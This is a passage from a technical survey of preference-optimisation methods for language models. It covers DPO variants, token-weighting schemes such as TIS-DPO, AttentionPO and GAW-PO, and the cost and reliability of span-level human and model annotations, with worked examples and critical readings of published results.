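$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(m - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right),$$

where $m$ is the scaled margin and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the worked example, the chosen response has a total log-ratio of 1.0, so there is no penalty and the loss stays at 0.607. If the totals were −0.2 and −2.0, plain DPO would have the same loss. With $\lambda$ = 1, DPO-Positive would lower the margin from 0.18 to −0.02 and raise the loss to 0.703. The penalty looks only at the total, though, so a large gain on "Canberra" could still mask losses on the words after it.

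Yuan and colleagues found that, on summaries of Reddit posts, plain DPO tended to lower the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. DPO-Positive and three other losses that directly reward the chosen response's log-probability all raised it. The test measured only probabilities, not the quality of the summaries.

Rewarding the chosen response too strongly can also make the rejected one more probable. In the numerical example with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, suppose the loss pushes the chosen response $k$ times as hard as the rejected one. The chosen response becomes more probable if $4k$ is greater than 5, and the rejected one becomes less probable if $5k$ is less than 9, so both happen only when $k$ is between 1.25 and 1.8. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its norm, which gives $k = 1.5$ here and, to first order,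 never makes the chosen response less probable or the rejected one more probable.

Anchored preference optimisation (APO), also from 2024, has separate losses for different kinds of data. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses' total log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$, its two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

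APO-zero is for pairs where the chosen response is better than what the model already writes, as corrections should be. It pushes $r_w$ up and $r_l$ down separately. APO-down is for pairs where even the chosen response is worse than the model's usual output. It lowers both $r_w$ and $r_l$ while widening the gap between them.

APO-zero doesn't remove the entanglement. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the pushes on the two responses are equally strong and the first step goes in exactly the same direction as DPO's. Later, if $r_w$ has fallen to −2 and $r_l$ to −4, the push on the chosen response is about six times as strong as the push on the rejected one, which helps the chosen response's probability recover.

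A simpler remedy is to add an ordinary supervised training term on the chosen response. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, DPO raised the share of planning problems without a usable answer from 1.8% to 93.6%. Selecting shorter solutions and allowing for wrong labels reduced this to 47.4%, and adding the supervised term reduced it to 9.0%. This shows that the term can repair damage from DPO, but not that near-identical pairs caused the damage, because the pairs in these experiments shared as little text as possible.

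Yuan and colleagues also suggest a loss that compares only the tokens that matter and masks the rest. Masking the text after an edit would change plain DPO, because the log-probabilities of that text don't cancel as those of the opening do. The mask would remove the conflicting pushes on the ending, but nothing in the loss would then keep the surrounding text probable. When Wu and colleagues masked all the unchanged lines in both versions of their repaired programs, the model could no longer write working code.

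## Weighting tokens without matching them

The responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many places, and even after GPT-4 rewrites them, most pairs still differ by far more than a minimal edit. Several methods therefore leave the responses unchanged and weight each token without matching it to a token in the other response. Like the matching methods, they score a response by a weighted sum of token log-ratios, but they get the weights from another source, such as a second model.

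The advantage of not matching tokens is clearest when the words that decided the preference have no counterpart in the other response. For example, if an annotator prefers "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney." to "The capital is Canberra.", a method that doesn't match tokens can assign any weight to "not Sydney".

Each pair still has only one label, and a positive weight changes the size of a token's update but not its direction. The harmless "city" in the worked example can therefore at best go unpenalised. The total weights of the two responses may also differ, in which case a drift shared by all log-ratios changes the margin, as it does under DPO when the responses differ in length.

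A weight also acts as a local $\beta$. In the earlier two-city case, the optimal log-ratios differ by 1 and "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.73. If both words have a weight of 2, a difference of 0.5 gives the same reward, and the probability is only 0.62. A larger weight gives a token a larger gradient early in training but a smaller change at the optimum. Training usually stops well before the optimum, so the larger gradient probably matters more in practice.

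### Two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate how desirable each token is by comparing two models. One model, $\pi^+$, leans towards good responses, and the other, $\pi^-$, towards bad ones. The weight is

$$\omega_t = \exp\left(\mu \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\left(\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, -0.5,\, 1.5\right)\right),$$

where the clamp replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. The constant $\mu$ is 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, so the heaviest tokens are those that look good in the chosen response and those that look bad in the rejected one.

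There are three ways to obtain the two models. The first takes the least compute and uses one model with two prompts, such as one instruction to be harmless and one to be harmful. The second trains one model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected responses. The third uses DPO to train one model on the original data and another on the same data with the labels swapped.

In the worked example, if the swapped model has moved exactly as far as the normal one in the opposite direction, every log-ratio in the original table doubles. "Canberra" then has a value of 1.6, which the clamp reduces to 1.5, giving a weight of 4.48. "Sydney" has a value of −1.2, which the clamp raises to −0.5, giving a weight of 1.65. The harmless "the" has a weight of 1.49, so the clamp removes most of the difference between it and the wrong word, "Sydney". Wider limits would restore the difference, but the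 method did worse with limits of −4 and 8.

The weights come with an argument from importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Each sample is multiplied by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Liu and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward, $R^*$, at every prefix, so that treating all tokens equally would be right. Among the distributions with this property, they choose the one closest to the real data $D$ in KL divergence:

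$$D^*(a \mid s) = \frac{D(a \mid s)}{w(s,a)}, \qquad w(s,a) = k\, e^{\mu r(s,a)},$$

where $k$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training on real data can imitate training on the ideal data if it multiplies each token's advantage by $1/w$. The KL penalty stays as it was, so it becomes $w$ times as strong relative to the advantage. Solving for the best policy, as in TDPO, then places $w$ in front of the log-ratio:

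$$Q(s,a) = w\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + w\beta \log Z(s).$$

The final loss resembles TDPO's, with a weight on every log-ratio and every KL term.

The theory suggests an exponential weight but does not establish that this weight is correct. In the two-city case, "city" always follows "The capital is the", and no reweighting can change the average reward of a token that is certain to come next. The ideal dataset therefore exists only if every such token has reward $R^*$. The values of $k$ and $\mu$ should also vary with the prefix, but the method fixes both. The solution for the best policy assumes that the weight is the same whichever token comes next, but the formula for $w$ depends on that token's reward.

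The measured gains in safety are nevertheless large. The table shows results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on two preference datasets. "Safe" is the percentage of responses that a safety classifier, Llama Guard, accepted, and "wins" is how often GPT-4 preferred the model to one trained with DPO:

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF: safe | PKU-SafeRLHF: wins | HH: safe | HH: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
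| DPO | 74.4% | – | 56.7% | – |
| TIS-DPO, two prompts | 75.9% | 49.4% | 55.9% | 52.4% |
| TIS-DPO, two supervised models | 89.6% | 66.7% | 81.4% | 69.4% |
| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | 96.7% | 79.3% | 92.6% | 83.8% |

Training the two extra models roughly triples the computation. Giving ordinary DPO three passes over the data instead of one raised its safety rate only to 79.8%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. On the more general UltraFeedback data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 7.3 on MT-Bench when trained with the version that uses two DPO models, compared with 6.6 for DPO. The results row for the version with two prompts may contain a copying error, because its safety, harm, helpfulness and MT-Bench scores are identical to TDPO's on both datasets.

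Liu and colleagues also report that the reward for the chosen response rises during training with their method, whereas it falls under DPO. The two results are not comparable, because the reward in their method includes the token weights. A few heavily weighted tokens can raise it while the response as a whole becomes less probable.

### Attention from a judging model

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* introduces *AttentionPO*, which needs no extra training. The method takes its weights from the starting model's attention while that model judges the pair. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier text. At each position, it gives every earlier token a share, and the shares add up to one.

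The judging prompt contains both responses without their labels and calls for a single-letter verdict. AttentionPO records how much attention the verdict position gives to each response token in the model's last layer. It repeats this with the responses swapped and averages the results, which takes two forward passes per pair. It then scales the weights so that they average 1 within each response. The first token gets a weight of exactly 1, because models tend to concentrate attention there whatever the token is.

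In the worked example, suppose half of the remaining attention in each response falls on the name of the city and the rest is spread evenly. "Canberra" gets a weight of 2 and "Sydney" gets 3.5, because the same share of attention gives a larger weight in a longer response. The harmless "the", "city" and "of" get 0.58 each. This ranks the tokens well, but the weights still total 5 and 8. Lowering every log-ratio by 0.1 therefore widens the unscaled margin by 0.3, as it does under DPO.

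Weights on real data can be much more extreme. For the Llama 3 base model, chosen responses averaged 269 tokens, and the heaviest token in each held about 12% of the weight on average, roughly 33 times its weight under DPO.

The derivation replaces the KL penalty with one that weights each token. Tighter limits on the most important tokens may seem counterintuitive, as the paper notes, but they are meant to protect against over-optimisation. The new objective has no exact solution, so the paper proves a bound on the distance between its approximate policy and the optimal one. The bound is too loose to be informative for real responses. For a response of 300 tokens, with log-ratios of at most 0.1 and weights within 1 of DPO's, the bound is about 11, although the distance can never exceed 1.

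The results against DPO are mixed:

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | AttentionPO | 21.6% | 20.2% | 6.52 | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
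| Mistral 7B, base | DPO | 18.6% | 14.6% | 5.85 | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, base | AttentionPO | 22.4% | 19.5% | 5.36 | 13.9% |

AttentionPO wins eight of the twelve comparisons, some by more than ten points. The large gains are on different benchmarks for different models.

### Agreement between gradients

GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, weights only the rejected response. Each token's weight estimates how much a penalty on that token would lower the chosen response's probability. This drop comes from the gradient entanglement that Yuan and colleagues described, which GAW-PO measures one token at a time. The drop is larger when the gradient of the rejected token's log-probability aligns more closely with the chosen response's gradient.

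The method compares $g_t$ with two directions: $g^+_{\text{pair}}$, from the chosen response in the same pair, and $g^+_{\text{all}}$, the average over all chosen responses. It keeps the larger inner product and converts it to a weight:

$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t, g^+_{\text{all}}\rangle\big), \qquad \omega_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right).$$

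A separate gradient for every token over all 7 billion parameters would take too much computation. Dutulescu and colleagues instead use about 160 million parameters derived from the main components of the model's weight matrices. Forward-mode differentiation then gives the inner products for all tokens of a response in one pass. Computing the weights for about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run, but later runs can reuse the weights.

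In the worked example, "The capital is" has the same gradients in both responses, so these words are likely to get low weights. After that prefix, "the" and "Canberra" are alternative next tokens, so their gradients tend to oppose each other and "the" gets a high weight. "Sydney" gets a high weight only if the model treats "The capital is" and "The capital is the city of" as similar contexts, so that raising the probability of one city after the first prefix lowers that of the other after the second. GAW-PO may therefore give more weight to the point where the responses diverge than to the mistake itself. The published examples fit this. In one, the response wrongly lists a gene as a drug, and the first token of the gene's name has a high weight while the token that completes the name has a low one.

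GAW-PO's token weights all lie between 0.27 and 0.73, because the number inside the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1. Dutulescu and colleagues describe the range as 0 to 1, where 1 would preserve DPO's full penalty. The average weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on every rejected response and distributes it differently among the tokens.

Halving the penalty gives a shared opening a net upward push, as Target-DPO and TD-DPO do. It also means that the loss penalises a general fall in probability. If two responses have 100 tokens each and every log-ratio falls by 0.1, DPO's margin stays the same, but with rejected weights that average 0.489, the unscaled margin shrinks by about 5.1.

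The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, or 0.97 points more than DPO. Almost three-quarters of this gain came from two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for code, while accuracy on GPQA's science questions fell by 3.5 points. The comparison also favours GAW-PO, because its learning rate was five times DPO's.

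A second experiment used the higher learning rate for both methods and varied $\beta$. The two did about equally well at the larger values. DPO did best near $\beta$ = 0.02, but at 0.002 the model it trained lost almost all of its ability. GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.82, at 0.002, and no DPO run matched it. This is better evidence for GAW-PO than the 0.97-point lead.

### Selected tokens, learned masks and added rewards

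*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SePO, which gives some tokens a weight of zero. It trains a small model with DPO and uses that model's log-ratios to select tokens for training a larger one. SePO keeps the 30% of chosen tokens with the highest log-ratios and the 30% of rejected tokens with the lowest. If it kept one token from the chosen response and two from the rejected one, it would compare "Canberra" with "the" and "Sydney". The loss averages the policy's plain log-probabilities over the selected tokens, without a reference model, so SePO is closer to SimPO than to DPO. Its lead over SimPO is also smaller than its lead over DPO. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 13.7% for DPO, 16.4% for SimPO and 17.5% for SePO.

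*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) learns the weights during preference training. A small network takes the reference model's internal state at each token and outputs a weight of zero or more. A simpler version computes the weights directly from the reference model's activations. In the paper's derivation, each weight depends only on the prefix, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" would have the same weight after "the city of". This avoids the inconsistency in TIS-DPO, where the weight depends on the token but the proof treats it as fixed.

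T-REG, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, propose, leaves the DPO score unweighted and adds a second term to the loss. The model reads each response under two prompts, one that requests a better version of the answer and one that requests a worse version. The ratio of a token's probabilities under the two prompts gives it a reward $\hat r_t$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the added term raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of the others. Zhou and colleagues scale this term by the same factor $\sigma(-m)$ that scales DPO's gradient, where $m$ is DPO's scaled margin. The push on each token is then the same as under DPO with a weight of

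$$1 + \alpha \hat r_t \ \text{ in the chosen response}, \qquad 1 - \alpha \hat r_t \ \text{ in the rejected response},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. T-REG is therefore a weighting method in its effect on the model, although the weights don't enter the margin. Its weights can also become negative. With $\alpha$ above 2, a good word in a rejected response could get an upward push, which none of the positive weights above allow.

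| Method | Source of the weights | Side weighted | Extra cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SePO | Log-ratios of a small DPO model | Both | Training a model of about 1 billion parameters | 15.5% on Arena-Hard, against 13.5% for DPO (Llama 2 13B) |
| SparsePO | A network trained with the policy, or the reference model's activations | Both | A small network, or none | Up to 2 points better than other methods on reasoning tasks |
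| T-REG | Two prompts for revising the response | Both, through a separate term | Two forward passes per response | Up to 3.8 points above DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.4 on Arena-Hard |

TGDPO also belongs to this group. It uses the token rewards of a model already trained on preferences as guidance.

### A target distribution at each prefix

*AlignDistil* (2025) takes a different route. It trains the policy to imitate a target distribution over the next token at every prefix. The target combines the reference model with a model already trained by DPO:

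$$q(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the target is the DPO model itself, and a larger $\lambda$ extends the change DPO made. If the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 after "the city of" and the DPO model gives it 0.73, a $\lambda$ of 2 produces a target of 0.88. AlignDistil adjusts $\lambda$ from token to token, which serves a similar purpose to a token weight.

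The policy and the target are distributions over the same vocabulary after the same prefix, so this stage needs no second response and no matching. The target's normalising constant is easy to compute because it sums over perhaps 50,000 next tokens rather than every possible response. However, the target depends on the DPO model's token credit. If that model had learned to avoid the harmless "the" instead of "Sydney", as in the altered policy described earlier, a $\lambda$ of 2 would exaggerate the error.

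### Whether weights measure responsibility

Papers on token weights usually start from the premise that some tokens are more responsible for a preference than others. Yang and colleagues support this premise with token rewards that GPT-4 assigned to 1,000 samples from an instruction-following dataset. In the chosen responses, the top 36% of tokens held 80% of the reward. In a question-answering dataset, half of the tokens held a little more than 80%, so by this measure the reward is uneven but still spread over many tokens.

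Even if some tokens are more responsible for a preference than others, a given set of weights may not identify them. A weight that measured responsibility would predict how changing a token affects the preference. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" in the rejected response should reverse or remove the preference, while replacing "the city of" with "the town of" should not. The papers on TIS-DPO, AttentionPO and GAW-PO don't run this test. They compare their weights with equal or random ones, or examine which tokens get the most weight.

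Two of them give enough detail for a direct comparison. The TIS-DPO figures are the percentages of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the GAW-PO figures are averages over 11 benchmarks at $\beta$ = 0.002:

| Weights | TIS-DPO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|
| From the method | 96.7 | 47.8 |
| Equal | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| Random | 21 | 44.5 |

The fall to 21% with random weights may be weak evidence. Liu and colleagues describe those weights as numbers between the clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew them evenly from that range, a quarter of the tokens had negative weights, which push the probability of chosen tokens down and of rejected tokens up. The comparison with equal weights is fairer and still shows a gain of almost 22 points.

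Much of GAW-PO's stability comes from a weaker penalty on the whole rejected response. Giving every rejected token a weight of 0.489 prevented most of DPO's collapse. Varying the weight from token to token added 2.1 points, but more than half of that came from a single programming test, HumanEval+. Scores on this test changed abruptly between versions of the method, falling from 75.4% to 63.0% when Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the average chosen gradient with two cluster averages, and returning to 75.6% with four. Without HumanEval+, the lead over equal weights is about one point.

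AttentionPO's heaviest tokens give the premise only limited support. For the base model, seven of the top ten were words of judgement such as "Yes", "True" and "Negative", but the paper ranks tokens by their share of a response's attention before it adjusts for length. The only word in a one-word answer gets the whole share, so words that often form short answers rank high automatically. Another reason for doubt is that attention from the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text, worked better than attention from the middle layers. The paper does not assume that attention can be interpreted.

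The quality of the judging model mattered. Training the instruct model with weights from the weaker base model lowered its length-corrected win rate from 60.8% to 48.5%, slightly below DPO's. Weights from the stronger model improved the base model's results on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The weights therefore carry useful information, but they show only which tokens the judge attended to, not whether those tokens made the response better or worse. If the judge attends to a correct fact in the rejected response, AttentionPO penalises that fact more.

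SePO's results also distinguish a token's usefulness in training from its responsibility for the label. On two larger Llama 2 models, training on half of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, so the other half added little but did no obvious harm. When Yang and colleagues trained the selecting model on less than 40% of the data, its poor selections left the smallest policy worse than it had been before preference training. In SparsePO, about 80% of tokens on film reviews had a weight of zero at first, and this share fell to as little as 20% during training. A token's responsibility for a fixed label can't change during training, so these weights must partly reflect the state of the model.

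Liu and colleagues come closest to directly checking whether the weights pick out the responsible words. They asked GPT-4 which words made a response harmless, then checked how those words ranked by weight. With weights from two DPO models, the words ranked at the 88th percentile on average, compared with the 69th for the version with two prompts. Random weights would put them near the 50th. GPT-4's choices are a loose standard, however, because the example in its instructions includes "use" and "any" among the words that make a refusal harmless.

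The same weights also tended to rise with a token's position in both chosen and rejected responses. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias and attribute it to the DPO models having more context at later positions. They multiplied the weight at position $N$ by $0.995^{N-1}$, so a token at position 200 keeps a little over a third of its weight. This raised the safety rate from 96.7% to 97.9%.

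## What dense labels cost

Each weighting method estimates from indirect evidence which words decided a preference. A person who has read both responses could judge the tokens, spans or steps directly, and such judgements are called dense labels. Few preference datasets contain them, mainly because they are expensive.

### From single tokens to marked spans

Suppose the two responses in a pair have 300 and 250 tokens. An annotator could make one judgement on the whole pair, one on each token (550 in total), or one on each pairing of a token from one response with a token from the other (300 × 250 = 75,000). At two seconds each, 550 judgements would take about 18 minutes and 75,000 would take almost 42 hours. In the worked example, the three counts are 1, 13 and 40.

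Most of the 75,000 would also be meaningless, because nobody has a preference between "capital" in one response and "of" in the other. Annotators therefore mark spans. They can label "Sydney" with one drag of the cursor and leave the rest of the response unmarked. This saves work, but it doesn't show whether the annotator approved an unmarked phrase such as "the city of" or never considered it.

A highlighting tool records character positions, but the loss is computed on tokens. "Sydney" occupies characters 28 to 33 of the rejected response, and a tokeniser can output the range of characters each token covers. A simple rule labels every token that shares at least one character with the marked span. If the tokeniser splits "Sydney" in two, both tokens get the label. If the annotator accidentally highlights the last letter of "of" as well, that word is also labelled, unless the rule requires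 the highlight to cover more than half of a token.

Language models that mark spans often give the wrong character positions. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had four models mark translation errors. For every model, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words it had quoted. The researchers instead searched for the quoted words and took the first match, which can be the wrong one when a word is repeated. In "Sydney is the largest city, and the capital is Sydney", this method would mark the first "Sydney", although the second is the error.

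### Reading time and marking time

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed span marking and ordinary comparison to find out how much time the marking adds. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about documents from Yelp, news sites, Wikipedia and AI research papers, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters answered each question twice. Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in both answers, ticked their reasons on a list, and then chose the better answer. The list came from a pilot study with other annotators and has 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one.

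The dataset covers 277 responses, with 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones (4.7 per response). The highlights contain about 115,000 words, or roughly 80 per span, so these labels are closer to judgements on paragraphs than on tokens.

The full protocol took 455 seconds per pair, 36 seconds (9%) longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. An average pair had about ten highlights with nearly four reasons each, so the extra time comes to about three and a half seconds per highlight, which is too little for marking to be a separate task. Marking probably replaced some of the thinking that a careful comparison requires anyway, as CH-Wang and colleagues also suggest. Annotators spent nearly all of the time reading a hard question, a source document and two long answers, and deciding between the answers.

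Marking took much longer relative to comparing in an earlier project. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, paid crowd workers to assess answers about a paragraph long. Marking the errors in one response took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as making six comparisons among four responses. Marking therefore took four times as long per response. But these workers had to look for every error, check facts against the source passages and write a corrected version. The annotators in the later study marked whatever struck them, so the 9% covers opinions collected during a comparison, not a complete search for errors.

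Ordinary comparisons can cost less than either project paid. The human labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Even the slowest took less time than the average plain comparison in the study of highlights, which took 419 seconds. At the $16.50 an hour that Wu, Hu and colleagues paid, that plain comparison would cost $1.92, and the average comparison with highlights, at 455 seconds, would cost $2.09. Long and difficult texts therefore raise the price far more than the marking does.

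Labelling the steps of a mathematical solution can naturally stop at the first mistake. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution. Labellers rated each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake. Without an answer key, anyone checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so recording where it occurs adds little work. In the worked example, this scheme would label "The capital is the city of" positive and "Sydney" negative, and leave out the full stop.

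Lightman and colleagues also saved labour by choosing to label solutions that looked convincing but had a wrong final answer. In a smaller simulation, where a large reward model replaced the labellers, this kind of selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

### Rewrites made from the marks

CH-Wang and colleagues used their marks to build preference pairs, not as token weights. They gave the marks and reasons to the same Llama model, which rewrote one disliked span at a time from left to right. If an annotator marked "Sydney" as factually wrong, the model might produce "The capital is the city of Canberra." Each version and the one before it form a pair with identical text up to the edit, just as RLHF-V's pairs are identical up to the first correction. A check on edit distance rejected sequences that changed several places in one step. The 277 responses produced 1,303 pairs.

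The researchers then trained the Llama model on different kinds of pairs and rated the results with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. People judged 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and a model judged 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts:

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from people | Elo from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
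| Final rewrites, supervised training only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single rewrites, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Single rewrites, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all the rewrites leads the one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which means people would prefer it about 73% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, but the gap was even larger with the model judge.

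An annotated pair of responses yields an average of 10.4 training pairs, made up of the comparison itself and one rewrite for each disliked span. By that count, the protocol is more than nine times as fast per pair as plain comparison. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against just counting pairs, because some kinds may be less useful for training than others. Their own results support the warning. Using 1,303 rewrites instead of 277 added only 14 points in the human ratings, equivalent to a 52% win rate and well within the margin of error.

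The paper describes the rise from 1612 to 1634 points as the gain from 9% more annotation time. But the model with 1612 points also learned from rewrites that needed marked spans. The model trained without any marks scored 1465, so the gain from the extra time is larger than the paper states.

It is less certain that the marks themselves produced this gain. The study included no model trained on rewrites that Llama made without human marks, and a general instruction to improve the answer might have produced part of the gain. The losses also differed, because DPO did best in validation tests on the ordinary comparisons and APO-down did best on the rewritten pairs. DPO could fail badly on the rewritten pairs, perhaps through likelihood displacement.

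The earlier project tested both kinds of label at roughly equal cost, though it used reinforcement learning. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained one model with rewards learned from marked errors and another with rewards learned from comparisons. On 200 test questions, people rated the first model's answer better on 61 (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. Chance could produce a gap of that size. The first model did make fewer factual mistakes, which its labels had targeted.

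### Disagreement about spans

In the study of highlights, all four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators did not have to mark every fault, so they might accept many of the marks that others made, and treat the variation as information about the range of human preferences.

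This view is reasonable if the annotators' marks lead to rewrites, because a response can improve in many ways and each improvement makes a valid pair. It is harder to defend if the marks become token weights and unmarked text counts as harmless, because two annotators who notice different faults would then train the model to penalise different words.

Published figures on agreement also depend on the measure. If one annotator marks "Sydney" and another marks "the city of Sydney", exact agreement is zero. Intersection over union, the number of tokens both marked divided by the number either marked, is 0.25. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the shares of each annotator's marked tokens that the other also marked, is 0.4. Under a relaxed measure that requires only some overlap, agreement is full. In *MisSpans* (2026), a study of false statements in fake news, agreement was also much higher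 on the relaxed measure than on the exact one.

Two workers rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, so Wu, Hu and colleagues labelled a whole unit as faulty if a marked span overlapped it. For factual errors the unit was the sentence, and workers agreed for 92% of sentences on whether there was an error. For irrelevance, repetition and incoherence it was the sub-sentence, the piece between commas or semicolons, and they agreed on 83% of these. The larger units make the labels more reliable, but they again mark harmless words as faulty, which marking spans was meant to avoid. The rejected response in the worked example is a single sentence, so this rule would extend the label on "Sydney" to "city" and "of".

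Agreement is often higher when annotators have something specific to mark. In *LiTEx* (2025), two people highlighted the words that supported a given explanation, and their intersection over union was 0.889. Their overlap with the original dataset's highlights was lower, at 0.66 and 0.71. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports an intersection over union of 0.768 among three annotators marking unsupported statements in model answers. Even after three rounds of training, annotators of toxic language in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reached only 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

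These studies use different measures and texts, so a change within one study is better evidence. Two annotators with experience of teaching English marked learners' errors for *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025). In the first batch, 18% of their highlights matched exactly and the token F1 score was 0.375. After they discussed their disagreements and the relevant guidelines were substantially rewritten, the figures rose to 52% and 0.699 in the next batch. Clear instructions evidently matter, though practice may have helped too.

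Prices quoted per pair often leave out preparation such as screening workers and running pilots. Wu, Hu and colleagues reviewed about 70 test submissions to find 15 suitable workers. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in 496 short texts at a total cost of nearly £800, including pilots. Each text had two annotators, so the price was about £0.80 per annotation. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and if only their work were usable, the price would be about £3.40 per usable annotation. Experts who reviewed a sample found no error in slightly over half of the marked spans.

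Whole-response labels are noisy too. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, people working without AI tools agreed with the verified human labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. But annotators comparing whole responses can account for missing text, which they can't highlight as a span. In the data of Wu, Hu and colleagues, 75% of responses left out relevant information, and annotators had to record this as a fault of the whole response.

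### Span and step labels from models

Language models can mark spans for a small fraction of what human annotators cost. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with crowd workers on short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The workers took 129 seconds per text and the model took 22.

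The researchers also checked samples of the marks without knowing whether a model or a worker had made them. They judged 45.3% of the workers' marks and 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, though the model sample also included propaganda in news articles. Even the correct model marks had only a 24% character overlap with human marks of the same category, or 51% if the category was ignored. Low agreement with people therefore does not prove that a model is wrong, since both may find real errors and miss others. But a method that penalises every marked token would still act on many wrong labels from either source.

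More recent results on translation are no better. On data from a 2025 competition, Almaghout and colleagues measured a character F1 score of 0.43 between human annotators but only 0.16 to 0.18 between models and humans. None of the four models was the strongest available in 2026, and two ran with reasoning switched off. Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. People gave these zero, as instructed, while the models consistently scored them highly. Collecting more labels from the same models would not average out this kind of error.

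Models label spans more reliably when they are given the source text or the span boundaries. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, GPT-4o had the correct source text and marked unsupported spans reliably. The labelling cost about $535, compared with the researchers' rough estimate of $3,000 for another dataset with human labels. *SpanUQ* (2026) tested labels on spans whose boundaries were already fixed. People agreed with the automatic verdict on 89.4% of 2,000 spans, a kappa of 0.618. But 22% of the 291 spans that the system labelled as incorrect were correct, so a loss that penalised all 291 would lower the probability of about 64 true statements.

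Steps have fixed boundaries too, but their labels can be just as subjective. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports 84% agreement between human reviewers and a language model's labels for a system that searches for information before answering. When a more advanced model reviewed the labels, its agreement with them had a kappa of 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The low figure is uncertain because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, but it is consistent with the difficulty of judging whether a passage of reasoning adds useful new information.

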